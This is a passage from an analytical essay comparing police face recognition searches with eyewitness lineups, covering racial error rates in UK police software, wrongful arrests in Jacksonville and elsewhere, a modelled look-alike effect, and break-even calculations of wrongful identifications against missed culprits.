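| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very uncertain, because the 0.04% rate for white people has a standard error as large as itself and probably reflects a single false match. The difference between the two rates is still far too large to be due to chance.

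Among Black people, the rate also differed greatly by sex. At 0.80 it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, compared with 5.3% for Asian men. Most people whom police arrest are men, so Black women, the group with the highest error rate, are a small part of police work. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive but created a new imbalance. The software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A missed match may help a guilty person and leave the victim's case unsolved, and victims are often of the same race as the offender.

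These rates probably understate how often false positives occur in real use, because the real database has about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery. If those photographs follow the racial mix of arrests, the database holds about 260 times as many white faces as the test gallery and 30 times as many Black faces. By NIST's formula, both groups would have many more false positives than in the test. The rate for white people would rise faster, so the ratio between the two groups' rates would shrink. This would not apply if the software adjusts its scores to the size of the gallery.

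### The dispute over the threshold

Police leaders knew about the imbalance more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

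Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. At that rate, the change would have cut searches with a possible match from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. Police described this as a serious loss, but the figures do not show how many of the lost matches were culprits. A "possible match" is any face that scores above the threshold, including an innocent person's, and a higher threshold should remove many matches to innocent people.

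In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, but probe images in real cases are worse, so the losses there would be larger. The council could have settled the question by checking how many of the leads removed by the stricter threshold had led police to the right person. Nothing in the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe suggests that it did.

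The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office did say that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software fell short of 99% at thresholds of 0.85 and above, so police were probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear.

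The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every result, and that no result counts as evidence. Police reissued the training, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

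The APCC, the association of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, said that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

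### The replacement software

Part of the problem was old software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another developer, Idemia, and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and an almost identical gallery. The right person always scored at least 3,981 in searches for people who were in the gallery, and no stranger scored above 3,051 in searches for people who were not. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors for any group.

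Differences reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 3.5% for white people, 6.6% for Black people and 9.1% for Black women. The racial difference was small enough to be due to chance, unlike the one in the old software. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the software missed about 10% of Black women and 4% of white men.

This is a large improvement, but the test that found no errors used good photographs and a small gallery. Blurred probe images and a gallery 100 times larger could close the gap between 3,051 and 3,981, and police would again have to choose between missing culprits and returning innocent people. The laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for poor images. If operators lower the threshold to get more leads, as forces did with the old software, they could bring back some of the imbalance.

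### The direct comparison, by race

The six-video test that gave witnesses and FaceNet the same lineups used two Black, two Hispanic and two white culprits. FaceNet did significantly better than the witnesses with the Black culprits. It did significantly worse with the Hispanic culprits than with the others, and had no clear advantage over the witnesses in identifying them.

The witnesses did about equally well with all three groups. This does not contradict the cross-race effect, because the participants were mixed (37% Black, 30% white and 12% Hispanic) and the researchers did not compare same-race with cross-race pairs. The software's result is also weak evidence about race, because there were only two culprits per group. One Black culprit's face was unusually prominent in the video, which may itself have helped the software.

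### Ratios and percentage points

Vendors have long objected to the way people report these differences. The Security Industry Association (2020) argued that ratios make small differences look large. One of its examples was a product with a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, a fourfold difference. This is a fair point about unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but a poor one about searching a database, which takes many. In a gallery with 10,000 Black women, a rate of 0.1% per comparison means about ten false matches in every search for a Black woman who is not in the gallery.

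Ratios can still mislead, as the police database software shows. The table below compares its rates with rough estimates for witnesses. Each rate is the chance of a false positive when the culprit is absent.

| Procedure | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | 7% (same race) | 11% (another race) | 1.6 | 4 points |
| Software at 0.85 | 0.0% (white) | 0.6% (Black) | Cannot be calculated | 0.6 points |
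| Software at 0.80 | 0.04% (white) | 5.5% (Black) | About 140 | 5.5 points |
| Software at 0.70 | 11.6% (white) | 51.0% (Black) | 4.4 | 39 points |

Witnesses are the fairest in every row when groups' error rates are compared by ratio, but software at a threshold of 0.85 is fairer than witnesses when the rates are compared by difference. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 improves the software's ratio from about 140 to 4.4, but it also makes a false positive nine times as likely in a search for a Black person. A regulator who capped the ratio at five would therefore approve the setting that harms Black people most and reject a much safer one. A better rule would require the actual error rate for each group, measured at the threshold and gallery size that police use.

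The rates in the table describe different risks, so they cannot show which procedure is safer for an individual. The witness's 11% is the risk to one named suspect. The software's 5.5% is the risk that a search returns anybody from about 60,000 photographs of Black people, so the chance for any one of them is roughly one in a million per search. That chance adds up because police run many more searches than any person faces lineups, but a reviewer still has to accept the software's result before it does harm.

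### Unequal exposure with equal error rates

Even software with identical error rates for everyone would put some groups at greater risk of a false match, because police photograph some groups at higher rates than others. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black people made up 9.6% of the Asian, Black and white people arrested, but only 4.0% of the population. Per head, police arrested them about 2.4 times as often as white people. If custody photographs follow the same pattern and every photograph is equally likely to produce a false match, a Black person chosen at random would be about 2.4 times as likely as a white person to be falsely matched.

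In practice, the software mostly returns people of the same race and sex as the person in the probe image, so who gets misidentified also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear first on the candidate list if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. The table applies the laboratory's percentages to 100 searches for people who are not in the database.

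| Race of the innocent person ranked first | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63 | About 6 |
| Asian | 23 | About 4 |
| Black | 14 | About 3 |
| Nobody returned | 0 | 87 |

The threshold cuts the number of Black people falsely ranked first from 14 to about three, although it raises their share of the false candidates from 14% to about 25%. Looking only at shares would therefore make the threshold seem worse for them. The test gallery had equal numbers from each group, so the shares in the real database would be different. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the software.

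Lineups have the same problem. If police put Black suspects in lineups on weaker evidence than white suspects, a smaller share of the Black suspects will be guilty, and a larger share of those identified will be innocent, even if witnesses identify both groups equally accurately. At the Ayala rates, about 10% of identified suspects are innocent when half of all suspects are guilty, and about 32% when only a fifth are guilty. That gap is larger than the one from the cross-race effect in the earlier calculation, and it would come entirely from police decisions made before any witness saw a photograph.

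## Does face recognition replace the eyewitness or choose whom the eyewitness sees?

In many of the known wrongful arrests, police used face recognition to choose whom the eyewitness saw. Police ran a search, a reviewer picked a face from the results, and an officer put that person's photograph in a lineup. When the witness picked the same person, police treated the match and the identification as two pieces of evidence. But both depend on the person's appearance, so an innocent person selected from the search results for resembling the culprit is unusually likely to be picked by the witness too.

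Witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests that followed a false match. That count comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Robert Dillon filed against police in the Jacksonville area of Florida. The Federation of American Scientists had counted nine such arrests by March 2026. The total keeps rising partly because some cases become public years after the arrest. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

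The "more than half" figure probably overstates how often witnesses go along with a false match, because nobody has counted the cases in which a witness rejected the person the software found. Police will often make no arrest in those cases, and the public will never hear of them.

### Two wrong men in Jacksonville

Dillon lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, where a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in November 2023. According to Dillon's complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen playing the security footage, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office probably searched with those photographs. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon.

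In January 2024, an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. She knew the man as a regular customer and had been working that night, but she had been busy and not heard everything he said to the girl. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. Police arrested him in August 2024 anyway, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

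The software returned an innocent man, and the sergeant passed on a similarity score as if it were close to an identification. The manager then picked the wrong man. By Dillon's account, the investigating officer's warrant application left out the licence plate result and did not mention that the suspect was a regular customer or that Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. These are one side's allegations, but local prosecutors have acknowledged that police had the wrong suspect.

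Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* is about a second man, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025, somebody in Jacksonville sold a stolen car to a buyer who had come with his brother. A face recognition search using security footage returned Richardson with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother, who had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller, then picked Richardson from lineups held at separate times.

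The buyer identified Richardson again at a court hearing, according to the sheriff's statement in Action News Jax's *JSO*, and a second judge agreed that police had grounds to arrest him. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. By then he had spent about three months in jail in two states, and WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

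The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that the software decided the case, because two witnesses also identified Richardson. Identifications by two people who had a long, close look at a culprit would normally be strong evidence, and the witnesses made the mistake themselves. But neither would have seen Richardson's photograph if the software had not returned it. The third identification added almost nothing, since the buyer had already seen that photograph in the lineup.

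The quality of the lineup is uncertain. Richardson told WSOC-TV that the other men in it looked nothing like him. The sheriff's office said it included "other potential suspects". If that is literally true, some of the faces were not fillers, and police could not have known that a witness who wrongly chose one of them had made a mistake.

In June 2026, prosecutors knew of only these two cases. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported on another innocent man in Jacksonville, a 38-year-old it calls "Nick".

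### Reviewers, witnesses and detectives

The same sequence occurred in Detroit, where the first person to single out Robert Williams, an innocent man, was an examiner who chose his photo from ninth place in a list of face recognition results. A photo lineup followed, and police held Williams for about 30 hours.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023. Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification*, an essay critical of both procedures, reports that a detective asked an analyst to run a face recognition search on footage of a woman who had turned up with the victim's phone. The software returned Woodruff's photograph, the analyst passed it on, and the victim picked her from six photographs. He had earlier driven the woman to a liquor store and a petrol station, so he had had a long look at her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman police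 wanted was not pregnant. The software, the analyst and the witness were all wrong, but the detective could have caught the mistake by checking what Woodruff looked like that month.

In Christopher Gatlin's case, the witness initially rejected the software's mistaken match, but a detective led him to reverse his choice. The witness, a security guard who had been assaulted, narrowed six photographs to two, set Gatlin's aside and identified the other man. The detective told him to think about his attackers' hair and complexion, and then to cover the tops of the photographs with his hand to imagine a hat. The guard changed his choice to Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!" If the other man was a filler, the guard's first choice was the kind of recognizable error that lineups are designed to reveal.

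Some arrests involve no witness. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police there ran a face recognition search on the photograph from a fake ID the thief used, and the software returned Lipps's picture from social media. A detective in Fargo then asked for an arrest warrant, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which relies on her lawsuit. Part of her time in jail was for alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio also alleges that a detective relied on a match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

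According to Lipps's complaint, the woman in the bank's footage looked different from her, with a different build and different tattoos. A fake ID can carry a photograph of someone other than its user, and a search could then match the photograph correctly and still name an innocent person. A witness who had met the thief might have spotted the mistake, so adding a lineup does not always make a bad match worse.

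Evidence unrelated to faces cleared several of these people. Richardson had timesheets and Lipps had bank records. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police jailed for ten days after a false match, had a money transfer receipt that placed him 30 miles from the crime.

### The look-alike effect

Suppose police find a suspect through a fingerprint at the crime scene, but the examiner has matched it to the wrong person. That innocent person has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so if a witness picks them from a fair lineup, the witness has added new evidence.

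A face search returns people who resemble the probe image, so if it returns the wrong person, that person will usually look like the culprit. An innocent suspect selected this way stands out in the lineup because of that same resemblance. This added risk is called the look-alike effect.

Dillon's complaint argues that police make the effect worse by choosing fillers who resemble the suspect. Those fillers are matched to the suspect rather than the culprit, so they look even less like the culprit. Choosing fillers who fit the witness's description, as the National Academies guide advises, avoids this problem, but the suspect is still likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A description such as "White man, about 50, short grey hair" fits thousands of people, and the software has searched among them for the one who looks most like the culprit.

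The lineup model that Wixted and Mickes fitted to the Houston police data can show how large the effect might be. In that model, the witness picks the face with the strongest memory signal if it is above 1.27. Signals average 0 for fillers and ordinary innocent suspects and 2.93 for guilty suspects, but a look-alike's would average more than 0. If *μ* is the suspect's average signal, then:

$$P(\text{suspect picked}) = \int_{1.27}^{\infty} \varphi(x-\mu)\,\Phi(x)^5\,dx$$

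Here *φ*(*x* − *μ*) measures how likely the suspect is to give a signal of strength *x*, and Φ(*x*)<sup>5</sup> is the chance that all five fillers give weaker ones. The integral is the chance that the suspect gives the strongest signal and it is above 1.27.

The calculation is simpler for an innocent suspect with no special resemblance. A single face stays below 1.27 about 89.8% of the time, so all six do in 0.898<sup>6</sup>, or 52%, of lineups. In the other 48%, the witness is equally likely to pick any of the six faces, so the witness picks the suspect in 48% ÷ 6, or about 8%, of all lineups.

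The table gives results for innocent suspects with different degrees of resemblance, measured in standard deviations of the memory signal. In the model, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 91% of the time. The table assumes that 35% of suspects are guilty, which is the Houston estimate. The last column counts only "positive" identifications, which need a signal above 2.28. All the figures are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how much more strongly witnesses respond to people found by a face search.

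| Innocent suspect's average signal | Witness picks the innocent suspect | Identified suspects who are guilty | Positively identified suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no special resemblance) | 8% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 42% | 51% |

A look-alike one standard deviation above the average is picked four times as often as an ordinary innocent suspect, and suspect-identification accuracy falls from 86% to 60%. Even witnesses who are sure would be wrong about one time in five, so the manager who was 100% sure about Dillon would not be very unusual.

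A second witness helps less than one would expect, because the same resemblance misleads both witnesses even if they have never spoken to each other. A witness is 11.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an ordinary innocent one (91% against 8%), but only 2.8 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent look-alike. If two witnesses see separate lineups and both pick the suspect, police who ignore the look-alike effect would calculate a 99% chance of guilt. The correct figure in this example is 81%.

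### How large could the resemblance be?

With a large database, a difference as large as one standard deviation is plausible. Suppose that 100,000 people in the database fit the description and that their similarity scores follow a bell curve. The highest score will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between scores and witnesses' memory signals is only 0.23, the top-ranked person's signal will on average be 4.4 × 0.23, or about 1, standard deviation above the mean.

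This calculation is crude, because real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out, and the reviewer may choose the ninth face instead of the first. People and software usually agree about which faces are similar, as Abbasi and colleagues found, but a witness's memory is much noisier than a direct comparison. The true effect could be smaller or larger than one standard deviation. It should grow with the size of the database, and the system that Florida police used had more than 38 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's complaint.

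The six-video experiment gives some indirect evidence. The researchers chose innocent suspects who resembled the culprits, and witnesses picked them 15% of the time after clear video and 28% after unclear video. In the Ayala experiment, where nobody selected for resemblance, witnesses picked innocent suspects about 7% of the time. The six-video witnesses also performed worse overall, so resemblance probably explains only part of the gap.

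Police could weaken the effect by using fillers who resemble the culprit as much as the suspect does, such as people on the same candidate list who were in prison at the time of the crime. In the model, if the innocent suspect and all five fillers average 1, witnesses pick the innocent suspect 16% of the time instead of 33%. But they also pick the guilty suspect 74% of the time instead of 91%, because the fillers look more like the culprit. Suspect-identification accuracy rises from 60% to about 72%, still well short of 86%, because the suspect was chosen using the same evidence the lineup is meant to test.

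Police can also find look-alikes without software. When they publish a still from a security camera and somebody calls to say it looks like a neighbour, the neighbour has the same disadvantage in a lineup, as does a person a detective found by looking through mugshots. But a caller compares the picture with the few hundred people they know, while software compares it with millions, so the software's look-alikes should be closer.

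### What else the reviewer sees

The reviewer is supposed to stop false matches before any witness sees them. But along with the faces, many systems show the reviewer the similarity score, which can lead to automation bias (deferring to the machine's output), and sometimes a candidate's criminal record, which can lead to contextual bias.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 members of the public two tasks. In each, participants compared a real security camera image with three candidates' faces, rated how similar each looked from 1 to 7, and said which candidate, if any, was the culprit. All the candidates were presumably innocent. In one task each face came with a random "biometric confidence score", and in the other with a random piece of biography.

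| Detail beside the face, assigned at random | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated a face as looking more like the culprit when it had a high score, but they were no more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings but a large one on the choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone in the biography task, 43 picked the man with the record, when about 28 would be expected by chance. Another 22 picked the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these 22 people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

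The experiment can't settle whether scores matter less than biographies. All the faces in the score task were white, all those in the biography task were Black, and most participants were white, so the difficulty of the faces may explain the difference. Each task used only one culprit. Few participants passed an attention check, which would usually make such effects look smaller than they are. The participants were not police reviewers, though many real reviewers have little training either. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

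One study found that a computer's ranking can change professionals' decisions. According to Stewart and Kukucka, Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Scores can also mislead people after the reviewer has finished. The warrant application for Dillon repeated the "93% match" to a judge, who had no way to know what the number meant. In the Richardson case, the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly called the score "a probability rating". Inquest plausibly suggests that witnesses, too, may be less careful if they believe technology has already found the culprit, but it cites no experiment on this.

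Biographical details can make evidence less independent than it should be. In a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A fingerprint examiner's judgement is independent of a witness's identification only if the examiner doesn't know about the identification, and the same is true of a face reviewer's judgement.

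Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and records until the reviewer has written down a decision, shuffling the order of the faces, and having a second reviewer check the result without knowing the first one's answer. They also suggest adding known innocents to the candidate list, such as people who had died before the crime. A reviewer who picked one of them would be making a visible error, as a witness does by picking a filler. These changes would catch more false matches, but any that remained would still look like the culprit.

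### Is a match enough reason to hold a lineup?

In their 2020 recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society, Wells and colleagues advised police to put someone in a lineup only if they have evidence-based grounds to suspect that person. Following this advice raises the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty, and therefore the chance that an identified suspect is guilty.

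A face match is evidence, sometimes quite good evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the top-ranked face was the culprit's 48% of the time when half the culprits were in the database, and about 10% of the time when a tenth were. The first figure is higher than the 35% estimated for Houston's lineups, so a match could pass a test that looked only at the base rate. The second is not much better than a hunch, and police rarely know which figure is closer to the truth.

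A lineup can also add much less evidence after a face match. The table below applies the lineup model to suspects police found through a face search and to suspects they found in some other way, such as a fingerprint. The figures are hypothetical and again assume that a look-alike's signal averages 1.

| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a witness picks a suspect found another way | After a witness picks a suspect found by face search |
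|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 24% |
| 50% | 92% | 74% |

A match alone may justify investigating someone, but it is a poor reason to hold a lineup next. It is better to look first for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone location, payment records or a link to the place. Jacksonville police requested evidence of this kind, the licence plate search for Dillon, the day before the lineup, but they held the lineup without waiting for the result.

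According to Inquest, Gary Wells goes further, saying that a match and an eyewitness identification together should not be the basis for charging anyone. The model supports this in most cases. Even in the better row of the table, the identified suspect has about a one in four chance of being innocent.

A strict rule that required more evidence would let some guilty people go. In a robbery by a stranger, the victim and the camera may be the only evidence, and the robber may have left no phone signal or payment record. A witness can also help an innocent suspect by rejecting a false match. Police could still use the lineup for that purpose and treat a rejection as more informative than a pick. In the model, witnesses fail to pick a guilty suspect 9% of the time and an innocent look-alike 67% of the time.

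### Clearing suspects and finding culprits

The software can also prevent mistaken identifications, mainly when police use it to check a suspect they found some other way. If a tip names someone and a camera recorded the crime, comparing the recording with a photograph of that person takes almost no effort and may rule them out before any witness sees the photograph.

Suppose 100 people become suspects through tips and 35 of them are guilty, as in Houston. Without a comparison, witnesses picking at the model's rates would identify about 32 of the guilty and five of the 65 innocent. Now suppose police first compare each suspect with the footage, and this comparison clears 10% of the guilty and keeps 10% of the innocent. Six or seven innocent people would reach a lineup. They would tend to look like the culprit, so witnesses would pick about a third of them. Witnesses would then identify about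 two innocent people instead of five, and suspect-identification accuracy would rise from 86% to 93%, but they would also identify about three fewer guilty suspects.

The 10% error rates are invented, and poor footage would raise them. A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a blurred image of the culprit can score low against the culprit's own photograph. But the example uses the same model in which the search-first procedure did badly, and it suggests that the order of the steps matters as much as the software's accuracy.

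Searching first can identify a culprit no witness knows. A shop may have a clear recording of a thief whom no employee noticed. In the Dillon case, the investigating officer had already searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry and found no suspect. Without the software, the case might well have gone unsolved and the man in the footage would have remained free, as he apparently did after Dillon's arrest.

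Supporters of face recognition can fairly say that the public count of wrongful arrests leaves out every correct lead of this kind. Police forces seldom publish how many culprits they would have missed without these searches, or how many innocent suspects a comparison cleared. They could get both figures from a log of every search if it also recorded whether police already had a suspect, and what evidence other than faces confirmed or ruled out the person the search returned.

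## How can two error rates be turned into one comparison of risk?

A regulator can compare the procedures by estimating how many innocent people each would identify and how many culprits each would miss. The error rates of the software and the witness are only inputs to those estimates. On illustrative figures, lineups that follow a face search identify fewer innocent people than ordinary lineups only if more than about five in six of the suspects found by the search are guilty.

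### Counting whole procedures

Suppose police test *N* suspects, one per case, with a lineup or some other check. Write *p* for the share of those suspects who are innocent (one minus the base rate), *f* for the chance that the test points to an innocent suspect, and *h* for the chance that it points to a guilty one. Then:

$$\text{wrongful identifications} = N \times p \times f$$

$$\text{missed culprits} = N \times \big[\,p + (1-p)(1-h)\,\big]$$

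Because a search decides who becomes the suspect, the software's mistakes mostly affect *p*, while the witness's mistakes affect *f*. The look-alike effect links the two, since witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent person found by a face search. The second formula counts more cases than the usual false negative rate because the culprit goes free whenever the suspect is innocent, whatever the witness says.

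For ordinary lineups, the Houston estimate gives *p* = 65%, and the model fitted to the same data gives *f* = 8% and *h* = 91%. For lineups after a face search, the same model gives *f* = 33% if the innocent suspect's memory signal is one standard deviation above a filler's.

Nobody knows *p* for lineups after a search, but we can estimate it roughly. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches with half the culprits in the gallery, the software ranked the culprit first 481 times and an innocent person first 519 times. A reviewer then accepts or rejects that face. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives error rates from Heyer and colleagues' tests of professional reviewers: 24% for those who did up to ten reviews a day and 10% for those who did more than 50. Untrained people were wrong 19% of the time. If the reviewer is wrong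 24% of the time about both culprits and innocent people, the reviewer accepts 366 culprits and 125 innocent people, so *p* is about 25%.

That may make the software look more accurate than it would be in police use, because the miss rate comes from kiosk pictures. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) points out that most accuracy tests have used better pictures than police often have.

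In the last procedure in the table, police skip the lineup and look for evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as phone location or payment records. In the table, this evidence wrongly implicates 1% of innocent suspects and confirms 50% of guilty ones, since some robbers leave no such trace. Both figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 suspects tested | Ordinary lineup | Search, then lineup | Search, then other evidence |
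|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects | 650 | 250 | 250 |
| Chance of identifying an innocent suspect | 8% | 33% | 1% |
| Wrongful identifications | 52 | 83 | 3 |
| Chance of identifying a guilty suspect | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| Culprits identified | 319 | 683 | 375 |
| Culprits missed | 681 | 317 | 625 |

Searching before a lineup more than doubles the number of culprits identified, but it also leads witnesses to pick 31 more innocent people. A judge who looked only at identified suspects would see an improvement, because 11% of them are innocent after a search, compared with 14% after an ordinary lineup. The percentage falls even though the number of mistakes rises, because correct identifications increase by a larger proportion than wrong ones.

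The good result in the last column is largely due to the requirement for other evidence. If police applied the same requirement to the 1,000 ordinary suspects, they would wrongly identify about seven people and find 175 culprits. On these figures, the software supplies suspects who are more likely to be guilty, which raises the number of culprits found from 175 to 375.

### The break-even point

With equal numbers of lineups, the two kinds of lineup produce the same number of wrongful identifications when

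$$p^{*} \times 0.33 = 0.65 \times 0.08, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^{*} = \frac{0.052}{0.33} \approx 16\%$$

If fewer than 16% of the suspects from searches are innocent, searching first means fewer wrongful identifications. The 25% in the example is above that threshold.

Only the ratio of 33% to 8% matters here. If witnesses pick a look-alike about four times as often as an ordinary innocent suspect, the search breaks even when it supplies innocent suspects about a quarter as often as ordinary detective work does. The table gives the break-even point for weaker and stronger resemblance, and for police whose ordinary lineups contain fewer innocent people than Houston's.

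| Innocent suspects in ordinary lineups | Witnesses pick 18% of look-alikes | Witnesses pick 33% | Witnesses pick 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| 35% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

The software must therefore meet a stricter standard in a police force that already chooses its suspects carefully. A product that reduces wrongful identifications in a careless force could increase them in a careful one.

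The reviewer's accuracy can also decide the result. If half the culprits are in the gallery, the reviewer has to be wrong less than about 15% of the time to get below the 16% line. In Heyer and colleagues' tests, the busiest professionals managed that, while the least busy did worse than untrained people. But if only a tenth of culprits are in the gallery, even a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time sends more innocent people than culprits to lineups.

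What police tell the witness also affects the risk. According to Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), an expert report prepared for Robert Williams's side, a detective in his case told the person who would view the lineup that face recognition had returned a suspect. Kovera cites a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine in which students looked for a vandal who was not in the lineup. When the instructions suggested that he was, 78% picked somebody, compared with 33% under neutral instructions. If a hint about the software doubled a look-alike's risk, the break-even point would fall from 16% to 8%.

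The person who picked Williams was a security contractor who had not seen the theft. She looked at the photographs with a still from the video in front of her. Kovera describes an experiment by Megreya and Burton that compared matching a face with remembering one. People chose from ten photographs that did not include the target. They picked somebody 20.5% of the time from memory, and 37.8% of the time with the target standing in front of them. These percentages count choices of any of the ten faces, so they are not values of *f*, but they give no reason to assume a lower *f* for a "witness" who is comparing pictures.

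A court needs a different break-even point, because it asks how reliable an identification is once a witness has made it. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* treats a 95% chance of guilt as the standard for conviction. If a good witness picks 46% of guilty suspects and 3% of innocent ones, at least 55% of suspects must be guilty for an identification to meet that standard. For a weaker witness, with rates of 31% and 7%, the figure is 81%. With rates of 91% and 33%, it is 87%, so a search would have to supply a guilty suspect nearly nine times in ten for a witness's choice to be enough without other evidence.

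### Cheap searches and extra cases

So far we have assumed that both procedures test the same number of suspects, which is unlikely in practice. An ordinary investigation has to find a suspect through a tip, a record or detective work, and many never find one. A face search takes little effort, and without a match threshold it always returns a candidate.

If the number of lineups triples, the break-even point falls to a third of its former value:

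$$p^{*} = \frac{0.052}{3 \times 0.33} \approx 5\%$$

Suppose only 10% of the software's suspects are innocent. It then causes 33 wrongful identifications per 1,000 lineups, compared with the ordinary 52. With 3,000 lineups instead of 1,000, it causes 99, so nearly twice as many innocent people are wrongly identified even though the error rate is more than a third lower.

The extra lineups also identify culprits, and a fair comparison has to count those identifications. The next table compares 1,000 ordinary lineups with 3,000 lineups held after face recognition searches. In the ordinary lineups, witnesses pick 52 innocent people and 319 culprits.

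| Innocent suspects after a search | Wrongful identifications | Culprits identified | Extra culprits per extra wrongful identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2,594 | No extra wrongful identifications |
| 10% | 99 | 2,457 | 45 |
| 25% | 248 | 2,048 | 9 |
| 50% | 495 | 1,365 | 2.4 |

A regulator who looked only at wrongful identifications would reject the software at 10%, although it would find 45 more culprits for each additional innocent person identified. At 50% that ratio is far worse, and witnesses would pick more than nine times as many innocent people as at 10%.

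The table holds *p* constant as the number of searches grows, but *p* would probably change. Police are likely to start with their clearest footage, so the extra searches would use worse pictures and produce more innocent suspects. The table also treats the new lineups as replacements for the old ones. If police add them to the ordinary lineups instead, there is no break-even point for wrongful identifications, because each added lineup can only increase the total.

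The extra cases may also be less serious. Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a report from the research organisation RAND, list searches for minor crimes among the main concerns. They also note that nobody has measured the benefits of police face recognition or weighed them against the risks. The column of identified culprits is therefore calculated rather than based on measured benefits.

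### How much worse is a wrongful identification?

Whether 45 culprits, or nine, or 2.4 are worth one more wrongful identification depends on how bad each error is. A simple loss function makes the judgement explicit. If a wrongful identification is *w* times as bad as a missed culprit, then:

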